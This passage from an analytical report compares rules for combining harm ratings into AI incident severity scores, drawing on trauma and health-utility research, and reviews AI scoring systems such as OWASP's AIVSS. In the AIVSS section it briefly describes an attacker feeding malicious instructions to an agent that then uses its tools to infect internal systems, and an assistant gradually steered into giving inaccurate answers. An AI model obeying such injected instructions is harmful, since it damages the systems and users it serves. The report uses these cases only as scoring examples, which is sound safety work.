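A and E score 5, D scores 4.5, C scores 4 and B scores 3. Under this rule, further harms matter only up to a point, which is close to how many people would talk about a bad incident.

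A cap of 1 is slightly too large. An incident rated (4, 2, 0, 0) scores 5 and ties with the incident that caused 200 deaths, so a cap of 0.9 would serve Singh's purpose better. The cap also takes effect too quickly, since one extra harm at level 2 is enough to reach it. As a result, (3, 2, 0, 0) gets the same score as (3, 3, 3, 3). Giving the other harms a weight below one half would delay this.

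The rest of Singh's method adds context factors with diminishing effect, then multiplies the result by the larger of two factors, one for the population affected and one for how far the damage spread. A final adjustment for confidence can only lower the score, and does so when the evidence is poor or the investigation is unfinished. This adjustment is questionable in a severity score because a catastrophe would score lowest in its first few hours, when investigators know the least about it and most urgently need to decide whether to put it ahead of other work. Reporting confidence separately would be safer.

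### Weights for groups of harms

The Choquet integral gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, motivate it with three options that score (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0) on two criteria. A decision maker likes the balanced option best and is indifferent between the other two. No weighted sum can express this preference, because the indifference forces the two weights to be equal, and equal weights give the balanced option 0.4 and the others 0.5. A Choquet integral with, for example, a weight of 0.3 for each criterion alone and 1 for both together still gives the balanced option 0.4 but gives the others only 0.3.

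A severity score, however, should usually count one extreme harm for more than two moderate ones. Suppose physical or financial harm alone has a weight of 0.9, and the two together have a weight of 1. An incident at physical level 4 and financial level 1 is scored in layers. Both harms reach level 1, which adds 1 × 1, and the remaining three levels are physical only, which adds 3 × 0.9, for a score of 3.7. Under the same rule, a single harm at level 5 scores 4.5 and two harms at level 3 score 3.0. An equal-weight average reverses that ranking, with scores of 2.5 and 3.0.

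The general procedure is to sort the ratings from lowest to highest, multiply each increase from one rating to the next by the weight of the group of harms rated at or above the higher of the two, and add the results. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, show the effect of the weights with two criteria. If each criterion has a weight of 0.5 alone, there is no interaction and the rule is an average. As the weights rise towards 1, one high rating is enough for a high score and the rule approaches the maximum. As they fall towards 0, a high score requires both ratings to be high and the rule approaches the minimum.

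Suppose a group's weight depends only on how many of the four harms it contains, with invented weights of 0.70 for one, 0.85 for two, 0.95 for three and 1 for four. The rule then simplifies to an ordered weighted average, which is 0.70 times the worst rating, plus 0.15 times the second worst, 0.10 times the third and 0.05 times the mildest. Incidents A and E score 3.5, D scores 2.95, C scores 2.85 and B scores 2.0.

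The Choquet integral avoids the impossibility that limits a weighted sum because the weights of the single harms don't have to add up to 1, so every harm can have a weight of 0.9. With weights of 0.70, though, an incident with four harms at level 4 still scores 4.0 and outranks the hospital deaths. The rule also subtracts a financial level from a physical one, so, like the maximum, it needs a given level to represent the same severity in every column.

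The larger problem is the number of weights. A full Choquet integral over n harms has 2ⁿ − 2 of them, which is 14 for four harms and 8,190 for thirteen. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) gives this formula and calls eliciting all the weights "almost impossible" even for a fairly small set of criteria. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces the count to (n² + n)/2, according to *RIGA* (2023). That is 10 values for four harms and 91 for thirteen.

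Grabisch and colleagues think the questions are manageable. They ask about hypothetical combinations in which each criterion is either neutral or good, and argue that people answer these less emotionally because no real option looks like that. Keeney and Sicherman's objection to extreme levels doesn't quite apply, because "good" need not mean the best possible. An incident scheme could similarly ask about combinations of level 3 harms, which assessors are more likely to have seen.

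### Overrides, decision tables and vetoes

If the score only has to place incidents in severity bands, designers can write the judgement down directly. An override fixes a minimum band whenever a stated condition holds:

final band = the higher of the formula's band and the override's band

One simple rule rates an incident Medium if its equal-weight average is from 1 up to 2, High if it is from 2 up to 3, and Critical if it is above that. This puts A, D and E in Medium and B and C in High. Two overrides can be added, so that any level 5 makes an incident Critical and any level 4 makes it at least High. A and E then move to Critical, and D joins B and C in High. The OECD paper's draft definition of a serious incident works like an override without a formula, since any one of the listed harms is enough.

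Overrides are easy to explain and add to an existing score, but they leave the faulty formula in place. An investigator who sorts the High band by average still reaches the home assistant (2.0) before the three road deaths (1.25). Overrides can also make an incident skip a band. An incident with a single level 3 rating averages 0.75 and is Low. If that rating rises to 4, the incident becomes High without being Medium first.

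A decision table drops the formula altogether. For the four harms, it could have these rows, with the first match deciding the band:

| If the ratings include | Band |
|---|---|
| any 5 | Critical |
| any 4, or at least three 3s | High |
| any 3, or at least three 2s | Medium |
| none of these | Low |

A and E are Critical, C and D are High, and B is Medium. Each row is a judgement that people can debate without mathematics. The SSVC version of CVSS 4.0 consists of rules like these. CERT/CC left out the numerical score because people often misread such scores and prioritise badly as a result. Its table gives the same bands as the official calculator, so teams can find the band without numbers. But a team with 200 High incidents still has to decide which one to open first, so CERT/CC goes too far when it takes the matching bands as proof that effective prioritisation doesn't need numbers.

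Tables also grow quickly. Four harms with six levels each have 1,296 combinations, and thirteen harms have about 13 billion, so the rows have to cover large groups of combinations. Someone should check by computer that raising a rating never lowers the band, because it is easy to introduce this error when several people edit the rows.

Outranking methods build such rules from weights and thresholds. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, describe ELECTRE TRI, a family of methods that sort options into ordered categories by comparing each option with a profile that marks the boundary. In a simple version for harms, an incident stays below the boundary if it passes two tests:

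1. The attributes on which it is no worse than the profile have a combined weight of at least λ, the cutting level.
2. On no attribute is it worse than the profile by more than the veto threshold.

In this example, the four harms have equal weights of 0.25, λ is 0.75, and the veto applies when an incident is more than one level worse than the profile on any attribute. The boundary between Medium and High is a profile of level 2 on every attribute, and the boundary between High and Critical is level 3 on every attribute. B passes at the lower boundary and is Medium. C fails there because it is worse than the profile on three attributes, but it passes at the upper boundary, so it is High. D has enough weight to pass at the lower boundary, but its level 4 triggers the veto, so it is also High. A and E trigger the veto at both boundaries and are Critical.

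Without the veto, A, D and E would all be Medium, below the benefits case, because each does little or no harm on three of the four attributes. This shows that the word "non-compensatory" can mislead. Under Peter Fishburn's strict definition, which da Silva Vieira and colleagues quote, a non-compensatory comparison can depend only on which attributes favour each option, not on the size of the differences. An equal-weight majority vote meets this definition, yet it would rank the home assistant as worse than the hospital deaths by three attributes to one.

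The standard version of ELECTRE TRI makes the veto gradual. For each attribute, a discordance index d rises from 0 to 1 as the option falls further short of the profile. The combined weight in favour, c, is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − c) for every attribute whose d is larger than c. The outcome is still a yes or no, because the option passes only if the result is at least λ. In Bouyssou and colleagues' example, higher scores are better, c is 2/3 and λ is 0.6. An option that scores 1.5 on its weakest criterion has a d of 0.75, which reduces the result to 0.5, so it fails. If it scores 2.0, d is 0.5 and has no effect, so the result stays at 2/3 and the option passes.

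ELECTRE TRI needs a profile for each boundary, weights, three thresholds per attribute and a cutting level, and *Electre Tri-Machine Learning Approach to the Record Linkage Problem* (2015) calls finding these values one of the method's main difficulties. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, advises against asking people for the weights, since the same weights mean different things in different models. It is better to ask which category an example belongs in. For a simplified model with one boundary and no vetoes, the analyst has to find out which groups of criteria, when met, are enough to place an incident above the boundary. Of the known methods, Hansel's needs the fewest questions in the worst case. It takes up to 10 for four criteria, but its formula gives 3,432 for thirteen.

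The resulting rules can be much simpler than the method used to derive them. Bouyssou and colleagues show that one of their models, with three criteria and two profiles, is equivalent to a list of twelve minimally acceptable options. The example for harms reduces to two rules. An incident is Critical if it has any 5 or at least two 4s. Otherwise, it is High if it has any 4 or at least two 3s. Designers could write rules this short directly as a decision table, without using the method.

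### The results side by side

| Rule | A (hospital deaths) | B (home assistant) | C (benefits stopped) | D (lorry crash) | E (pension loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Worst-first | 5000 | 2222 | 3330 | 4100 | 5000 |
| Sum of squares | 25 | 16 | 27 | 17 | 25 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 625 | 64 | 243 | 257 | 625 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement product | 1 | 0.870 | 0.936 | 0.840 | 1 |
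| Multiplicative, every k = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Dominant harm (adapted, cap 1) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Choquet (ordered weighted average) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| Average with overrides | Critical | High | High | High | Critical |
| Decision table | Critical | Medium | High | High | Critical |
| ELECTRE TRI (simple version) | Critical | Medium | High | High | Critical |

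Five of the numerical rules rank the catastrophes first, then the lorry crash, the benefits case and the home assistant. They agree on these five incidents but can disagree on others. The maximum and worst-first rules rank a single catastrophe, scored (5, 0, 0, 0), above an incident scored (4, 4, 4, 4). Fourth powers and the Choquet weights rank it lower, and the adapted dominant-harm rule ranks the two equally.

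The rules also differ in how many numbers somebody has to choose and defend, on top of the level definitions:

| Rule | Four harms | Thirteen harms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, worst-first | 0 | 0 |
| Power mean with equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Dominant harm (adapted) | 2 | 2 |
| Multiplicative function | 4 | 13 |
| Choquet, pairs only | 10 | 91 |
| Choquet, all groups | 14 | 8,190 |
| ELECTRE TRI, two boundaries | 24 | 78 |

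The count for ELECTRE TRI assumes that both boundaries use the same thresholds. Decision tables and overrides don't fit into this table because their counts depend on how many rows or conditions the designers write.

A rule with few numbers is usually easier to explain, but not always. "Critical, because 200 people died" is enough to explain a rating from a maximum, an override or a row of a decision table. A rating from the dominant-harm rule takes one more sentence to explain. A power mean has only one number to choose, but it is hard to explain to a victim's family why the exponent is 4. A Choquet integral could produce a sensible ranking that nobody outside the project can check by hand, unless the designers restrict it to an ordered weighted average.

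Rules that keep extreme harms from being averaged away are also more sensitive to an error in a single rating. If an assessor rates one harm a level too high, an equal-weight average of four ratings rises by 0.25, but the maximum may rise by a full level. Suppose assessors overstate each rating by one level 10% of the time, independently, and never understate it. The home assistant has four ratings of 2, so its maximum would be too high 34% of the time, compared with 75% if it had thirteen ratings of 2. Schemes with many categories therefore need a second assessor more for the top rating than for the rest.

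Bands also create jumps, since one more death can move an incident from High to Critical. Singh's method deals with this by rating confidence in the decision on whether an incident triggers a regulatory duty as high, medium or low, and it requires a person to review low-confidence cases. An override or decision table could do the same for any incident whose band would change if one rating moved by one level.

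## What injury and health scores show about extreme harms

So far, these rules have been tested only on whether they rank five invented incidents sensibly. Medicine offers stricter tests. Doctors and health economists have spent decades combining ratings of several injuries or illnesses in one patient, and they can compare the combined scores with which patients died, or with how bad people say the combination would be.

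### Why the Injury Severity Score squares its ratings

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades each injury from a road crash separately: 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 severe but not life-threatening, 4 life-threatening with survival probable, and 5 critical with survival uncertain. Its creators warned doctors against averaging the grades because the relationship between them was "almost certainly non-linear".

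Baker, O'Neill and colleagues (1974), in *The Injury Severity Score*, looked for a better way to combine the grades that the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) gives to a person's separate injuries. They studied 2,128 people whose road injuries had killed them or put them in one of eight Baltimore hospitals in 1968 and 1969. At the time, the AIS gave grades 6 to 9 to anyone who died within 24 hours, whatever their injuries, so those grades predicted death by definition. Baker and colleagues dropped them and rated every injury as if they didn't know the outcome.

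The death rates show why neither a plain sum nor the worst grade was good enough:

| Grades of the two worst-injured body regions | Died | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and at most 1 | 6% | 4 or 5 | 16 or 17 |
| 5 and 0 | 22% | 5 | 25 |
| 4 and 3 | 24% | 7 | 25 |
| 4 and 4 | 60% | 8 | 32 |

Adding the grades gives the two middle rows different scores, although their death rates were almost identical. The maximum rule ranks a single grade 5 injury above two grade 4 injuries, although patients with two grade 4s died nearly three times as often. The complement product underestimates the combined risk. If two grade 4 injuries each carried a separate 6% risk of death, together they would kill about 12% of patients, but the observed rate was 60%.

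Baker and colleagues tried squares because a quadratic is the simplest non-linear relationship. Their Injury Severity Score (ISS) takes the worst grade in each body region, squares the three highest and adds them. A patient with a torn aorta (5), several broken limbs (4) and internal bleeding (3) scores 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. Including a fourth region made no appreciable difference. The ISS accounted for 49% of the variation in death rates, compared with 25% for the worst grade alone. The 49% may be somewhat high, because they developed the formula using data from the same patients.

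Squaring the grades is a fairly mild correction. In the example incidents, it left the benefits case (C) just above the hospital deaths (A), by 27 to 25. But a lone grade 5 injury killed only about one patient in five, so it is a poor match for the top of an incident scale. An injury that nobody survives is a closer match, and the modern AIS grades it 6. One such injury automatically sets the total to 75, the highest possible score, according to QxMD's online calculator, *Injury Severity Score*.

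Scoring any grade 6 injury as 75 is an override. Without it, a lone grade 6 would score 36, below the 41 for a grade 5 and a grade 4. Baker's study provides no evidence for the number 75, which is the score for three grade 5s, because it used no grade above 5. If an incident scheme applied the same override to any level 5 harm, A and E would score 75, C 27, D 17 and B 12. The lorry crash would still rank below the benefits case, because the override doesn't apply to level 4 harms.

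The ISS also leaves out who was hurt. Among patients scoring 10 to 19, those aged 70 or over died at more than eight times the rate of those under 50. An incident score that rates only the type of harm would likewise miss the difference between an outage that affects healthy adults and one that affects patients on ventilators.

### Later scores and the single worst injury

The ISS counts only the worst injury in each body region, so a patient with two grade 4 chest injuries and a grade 2 leg injury scores 20. The New Injury Severity Score (NISS) counts the three worst injuries wherever they are, which gives the same patient 36. *Injury Severity Scoring*, a guide for surgeons, reports that the NISS has statistically outperformed the ISS. It also says the ISS is not useful for triage, because doctors don't know all the injuries until they have investigated and operated. Investigators of AI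 incidents also don't know all the harms in the first few hours.

The advantage of the NISS over the ISS seems to be small. *Predictive performance of ISS and NISS for clinical outcomes in severely injured trauma patients* compared the two scores in 1,112 patients. The NISS was higher for 76% of them, but the scores did not differ significantly in how well they predicted deaths in hospital. The paper cites two earlier studies with large registries that favoured the NISS and several smaller ones that found no significant difference. All 1,112 patients had a NISS of at least 16, so the comparison left out the mild cases that any score can identify.

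Counting the serious injuries improves predictions a little more. Di Bartolomeo, Ventura and colleagues (2011), in *The counterintuitive effect of multiple injuries in severity scoring*, analysed 2,488 cases from an Italian trauma registry and found that adding the number of injuries improved the NISS's predictions. Wong, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2016), in *Combining the new injury severity score with an anatomical polytrauma injury variable*, added to the NISS a yes-or-no term for injuries of grade 3 or above in at least two body regions, and the combination predicted death better than the NISS or the ISS.

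The result that most favors scoring only the worst injury comes from Australia. Hospitals there can use a score called ICISS, which is based on the proportion of past patients with each diagnosis who survived. One version multiplies these proportions, so a patient whose injuries have survival rates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. This is the complement product, expressed as survival instead of harm. The other version uses only the lowest rate, so the same patient scores 0.8.

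*Identification and internal validation of models for predicting survival and ICU admission* tested the worst injury alone and the product on hospital records from New South Wales for 2010 to 2014. The worst injury alone predicted death within 90 days better. With age and sex included, it scored 102,256 on an index of model fit where lower is better, against 104,572 for the product. The difference is unlikely to matter clinically, according to the study. All the models tested did well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, they assigned the higher risk to the one who died 89% to 92% of the time.

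This seems to contradict Baker, who found that the worst grade alone predicted much less than the full score. One likely reason is that five grades are coarse. Thousands of patients share a worst grade of 4, and a second injury helps to tell them apart. ICISS has a separate survival rate for each diagnosis, and that rate already reflects the other injuries that usually come with it, so multiplying the rates may count those injuries twice. *A Trauma Mortality Prediction Model Based on the Anatomic Injury Scale* (Osler, Glance and colleagues, 2008) also replaced experts' grades with severities estimated from data for each injury. For incident scores, this suggests that describing the worst harm more finely (as a number of deaths, for example) may help more than finding a better way to combine broad levels.

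### The UK's extra deduction for extreme problems

Many harms don't kill anyone, and health economists assess these by asking people how bad different states of health would be. The EQ-5D questionnaire describes health on five dimensions. Its original version, EQ-5D-3L, has three levels for each dimension (no problems, some problems and extreme problems), which gives 243 possible states. A state's code lists its five levels, so 11131 means extreme pain and no other problem.

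Dolan (1997), in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes*, explains how a team at the University of York valued these states for the UK. In 1993, interviewers asked 3,395 adults to imagine ten years in a given state, followed by death, and to say how many years in full health would be equally good. If the answer was four years, the state was worth 0.4. States that seemed worse than death got negative values. No respondent could value all 243 states, so the survey covered 42 of them, plus unconsciousness, and Dolan used the 2,997 complete sets of answers to fit a formula for the rest:

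value = 1 − 0.081 − the deductions for each dimension − 0.269 if any dimension is at level 3

The 0.081 applies to any state other than full health. The last deduction is the N3 term.

| Dimension | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

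Extreme pain alone scores 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.269 = 0.264, while moderate problems on all five dimensions score 0.516. Respondents' own average values were 0.20 and 0.50, so they considered extreme pain alone much worse than five moderate problems. Removing the N3 term (0.269) without changing the other numbers raises the score for extreme pain to 0.533, which wrongly ranks it as less severe than the five moderate problems.

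Dolan added the N3 term because without it the formula scored mild states too low and severe states too high. Terms for interactions between particular dimensions did not significantly improve the fit. The N3 term applies only once, however many dimensions are at their worst, and it doesn't guarantee that an extreme problem scores worse than any combination of milder ones. Being unable to perform usual activities, with no other problem, scores 0.556, which is better than the score for five moderate problems.

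The formula's values differed from the measured averages by a mean of 0.039. Dolan also fitted the formula to two-thirds of the respondents and tested it on the remaining third. The mean error rose only to 0.046, and N3 was nearly the same, at 0.272. This is good evidence that other people in Britain would have given similar answers. It is weaker evidence that the formula is accurate for the 200 or so states that nobody valued, because both groups had valued the same 42.

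The size of the penalty varies with the respondents and the method, so a designer cannot treat 0.269 as a general fact about extreme harms. It was 0.219 for men under 60 and 0.364 for women of 60 or over. Fitting the formula to median instead of individual values reduced it to 0.163. In a separate study, 236 people rated the states on a visual scale, and the penalty grew from 0.147 for a state lasting one month to 0.211 for one lasting ten years.

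England's 2018 values for EQ-5D-5L, the five-level version of the questionnaire, omit the N3 term and subtract only one amount per dimension. Under these values, extreme pain alone is worth 0.665 and moderate problems on all five dimensions are worth 0.593, which reverses the order in the earlier example. The wording of the levels and the valuation method both changed, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Still, the N3 term is stronger evidence that an additive score can need a correction at the extreme than that it always will.

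An incident score could copy the idea by adding a fixed bonus to the average rating whenever any harm reaches level 5. The bonus would have to be more than 1 point for A and E to overtake C. Unlike with a minimum band, other harms would still raise the score, so 200 deaths and a data leak would score higher than 200 deaths alone.

### Multiplying in the Health Utilities Index

The Canadian Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) has no special term for extremes. It rates vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain on five or six levels each. Every level has a multiplier, which is 1 if there is no problem, and the score is

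utility = 1.371 × (product of the eight multipliers) − 0.371

where 1 is full health and 0 is death. The worst level of pain has a multiplier of 0.55, so on its own it gives a utility of 0.38, a loss of 0.62. The worst level of emotion (0.46) gives 0.26, a loss of 0.74. Together they give −0.02, slightly worse than death. The combined loss is 1.02, well short of the 1.36 that a sum would give.

This is Keeney's formula with an interaction constant of about −0.99, almost the same as the complement product's −1. It behaves better than the complement product did on the example incidents because the top level of one harm doesn't use up the whole scale. The worst pain alone accounts for only about 45% of the loss from all eight problems at their worst.

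*Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3 system* (2002) tested the formula on data that had not been used to estimate it. One survey in Hamilton, Ontario, provided the data for the estimate, and a second provided independent scores for 73 health states. The formula's scores and the second survey's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical values. According to AQoL, an Australian group with its own questionnaire, the HUI3 weights came from just 256 people, so a multiplicative formula doesn't need an enormous survey. However, the 0.88 covers states ranging from mild to dreadful, and it could hide sizeable errors among the worst few.

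### Two illnesses at once

Patients often have more than one illness, but researchers usually know only the value of living with each illness alone. Suppose one illness leaves people at 0.8 and another leaves them at 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full health. For people with both, adding the losses gives 0.5, multiplying the values gives 0.56, and counting only the worse illness gives 0.7.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health loss worldwide, gives each illness a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). When a patient has several illnesses, the study combines their weights with the complement product, so weights of 0.2 and 0.3 give 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44. The total can't exceed 1, however many illnesses the patient has. Adding the weights could give a total above 1, which would rate a living patient as worse off than a dead one, and the scale doesn't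 allow for states worse than death.

*Estimating health state utility values for comorbid health conditions* (Ara and Wailoo, 2010) reviewed 11 studies that checked such estimates against measured values. The table shows results from three surveys, where the typical error is the square root of the reported mean squared error. An adjusted baseline compares patients with people who lack the illnesses, instead of with perfect health.

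| Survey and baseline | Pairs of illnesses | Measured values | Add | Multiply | Worse illness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, perfect health | 760 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.046 |
| US, adjusted | 760 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| England, perfect health | 91 | 0.36 to 0.92 | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.121 |
| England, adjusted | 91 | 0.36 to 0.92 | 0.101 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Wales, adjusted | 32 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.062 |

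The US and English surveys used EQ-5D values. The Welsh one used SF-6D, a scale that stops at 0.3, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the others. (The review's text says multiplying also beat the worse-illness rule in Wales, but its own figures show the opposite.)

The worse-illness rule did best in the American data, where few pairs were very severe. In the English data, where most measured values were below 0.6, the rule understated the combined loss by about 0.10 on average, with larger errors for sicker patients. This is the most relevant finding for anyone considering the maximum rule, because a rule that performs very well on a database of mild cases can still fail on severe ones.

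Adding the losses from separate illnesses sometimes worked as well as any other method. Among 89,226 older Americans, the mean squared error was 0.0104 for adding and 0.0103 for multiplying. In a survey of 5,224 people in Singapore, the effect of having diabetes and another chronic illness did not differ significantly from the sum of their separate effects. Both studies used SF-6D health scores, and in the American study most illnesses lowered the score by only 0.02 or 0.03. When losses are that small, their product is tiny, so adding and multiplying give nearly the same result.

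Rules fitted to the data usually did best. Anirban Basu and colleagues asked 207 men at prostate biopsy clinics to value impotence alone, three other conditions alone, and impotence combined with each of them. Their fitted rule was

combined loss = 0.05 + 0.72 × larger loss + 0.33 × smaller loss − 0.18 × product of the losses

For losses of 0.3 and 0.2, this rule gives 0.32, slightly more than the worse condition alone. It cut the mean squared error by up to half compared with the three simple rules. The Choquet weights and the dominant-harm rule also give most of the weight to the worst harm and some to the next, so it is encouraging that real judgements fit this pattern. The exact coefficients deserve less trust, because when Ara and a different co-author fitted the same kind of rule to the English survey, none of its coefficients was statistically significant, even though it had the smallest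 errors of any method.

Flaws in the data affect all these comparisons. In the American survey, for about a quarter of the pairs of illnesses, people with both had better measured health than people with only the worse one. A second illness should not improve health, so people with both probably had milder forms. In two of the clinic studies, including Basu's, between 28% and 40% of answers rated a combination of conditions as better than one of those conditions alone.

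The estimated loss also depends on the baseline. People with a history of heart attack or angina averaged a health score of 0.632 in English surveys, which is 0.368 below full health. People of the same age without that history averaged 0.813, so only 0.181 of the loss is plausibly due to the heart condition. Using the larger figure for each illness double-counts ordinary age-related health problems. An incident assessor could make the same mistake by blaming an AI system that stopped people's benefits for all of their debt if those people were already poor.

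### From one patient to many victims

All these scores describe one person, who can die only once. That is a good reason for each additional loss to count for less, as it does in the HUI3 and the burden-of-disease formula. This reason doesn't apply when the harms fall on different people, because one victim's death doesn't reduce another's financial loss.

Designers could therefore combine harms first for each victim and then across victims. If each person in the benefits case suffers three losses of 0.3, on a scale where 1 is as bad as death, the complement product gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 per person, and the total for 3,000 people is 1,971. Even for one victim, a diminishing rule is right for only some combinations of harms. Baker's patients with two serious injuries died much more often than the separate risks would predict, and losing both income and access to medicine could be similarly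 dangerous.

The injury scores could also be tested by how well they predicted deaths. In an AI incident, the deaths are usually part of the rating, so checking the score against them would be circular, a problem Baker avoided by dropping grades 6 to 9. For most other harms, no later event shows how bad the incident was. The health surveys are the better model because they measure judgements directly, and researchers could ask people to compare a hospital disaster with a pension loss in much the same way.

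Surveys can also measure the severity of extreme outcomes that are rare in incident records. Few of the cases in the AI Incident Database can have been catastrophes. Dolan had 3,289 valuations of the worst possible EQ-5D state without needing to find anyone in that state. But people agreed less about extreme states than about mild ones. The standard deviation of their valuations was 0.24 for slight trouble with walking and 0.60 for extreme pain, so a survey about AI catastrophes would probably need many respondents and should report the spread of their answers as well as the average.

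## Scoring systems built for AI

Many designers of AI scores have started from computer security, so their systems rate weaknesses that an attacker could use rather than harm that people have suffered. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes AIVSS for flaws in AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for types of failure in AI systems. Only two of the systems below rate incidents: PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* and MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

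| System | What it rates | How it combines the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an AI agent | Raises a CVSS score by an average of ten features of the agent, then lowers it for safeguards |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity (draft) | A jailbreak | Adds four ratings, with a stopping rule and an override |
| CORTEX | A type of failure | Multiplies likelihood by impact, then applies modifiers and a simulation |
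| AISSI | A security incident | Weighted sum of five ratings |
| MIT tracker | An incident | Keeps 13 ratings separate |

### Whether CVSS can tell attacks on language models apart

Part of the case for new scores comes from an early test of existing ones. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, and rated each with four security methods (CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating). A method that can distinguish serious attacks from mild ones should give them different scores, but the scores varied very little. Methods with broadly worded factors separated the attacks better than those with fixed technical options, such as CVSS.

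CVSS scores vulnerabilities partly by how close an attacker must get to the machine. This rarely distinguishes attacks on online chatbots, because nearly all of them come over a network. CVSS also scores damage to data and services, but a jailbreak can produce dangerous output without damaging either.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, though. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rate each factor, averaged the answers, and then checked the models' reasoning themselves. Averaging pulls ratings towards the middle whenever the models disagree, so the method may have caused some of the sameness. To validate the method, they also had the models rate nine known software flaws. The models reproduced the official CVSS ratings exactly for seven flaws, but all four SSVC ratings for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the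 differences mainly to changes in technology since the official ratings.

Low variation in the ratings is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, and the study had no independent measure of severity. Newer models might give better ratings, but a repeat of the study would still lack that measure.

### How AIVSS builds on CVSS

OWASP kept CVSS and added to it. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. An assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0, then rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full):

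- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to switch identities or permissions
- links with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The score is then

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

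AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no method is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's tool-misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent on the public internet, and the agent uses its code-writing tools to infect the company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4. Eight of the agent's features rate 1, while memory and self-modification rate 0.5, for a sum of 9.0. With the default threat multiplier, the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.524. With no deduction for safeguards, the total is 9.924, which rounds to 9.9.

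Dividing everything by 10 shows what kind of rule this is:

AIVSS / 10 = [1 − (1 − CVSS / 10) × (1 − average rating × threat multiplier)] × mitigation factor

The part in square brackets is the complement product again, with only two terms. The result can't fall below the CVSS score until the mitigation factor applies, so a severe flaw stays severe however simple the agent is. But the second term contains a plain average of the ten features, so one fully present feature adds at most a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10.

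Suppose a flaw scores 6.0 on CVSS, and the agent can act without approval using powerful tools but has none of the other eight features. The ratings add up to 2, and the flaw scores 6.8 (Medium). If the agent instead has a limited form of all ten features, the ratings add up to 5 and the same flaw scores 7.9 (High), though many people would worry more about the first agent.

Averaging is less of a problem here than it is for harms, because these features are reasons to expect harm to spread, not harms themselves. Using the highest feature rating instead would be worse, because each of OWASP's ten example flaws involves an agent with at least five features rated 1, so all ten flaws would rise to 9.8 or above. The formula gives all ten features equal weight. A better fix might be to give more weight to the features that matter most for each type of flaw, which OWASP already publishes in a table.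 For tool misuse, the table lists autonomy, tools and language.

### A multiplier that adds most to the mildest flaws

AIVSS adds a share of the gap between a flaw's technical score and the maximum score, so the mildest flaws gain most. In the goal-manipulation example, where an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers, the score rises by 5.0 points, from 2.1 to 7.1. The score for tool misuse rises by 0.5. OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but a multiplier would add most to the worst flaws.

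Taken literally, the formula gives a score above zero even to a flaw with no impact. With a CVSS score of 0 and the same agent, the result is 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3. CVSS has a rule that a flaw with no impact scores zero, and the AIVSS formula needs one too. OWASP advises users to restrict the agent when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, because patching alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". Patching would indeed change the score little, but the agent cannot amplify a flaw that a patch has completely removed.

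OWASP has scored the same ten types of flaw in two versions of AIVSS:

| Flaw | CVSS | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration of other agents | 9.4 (8.3 in version 0.5) | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Access control | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
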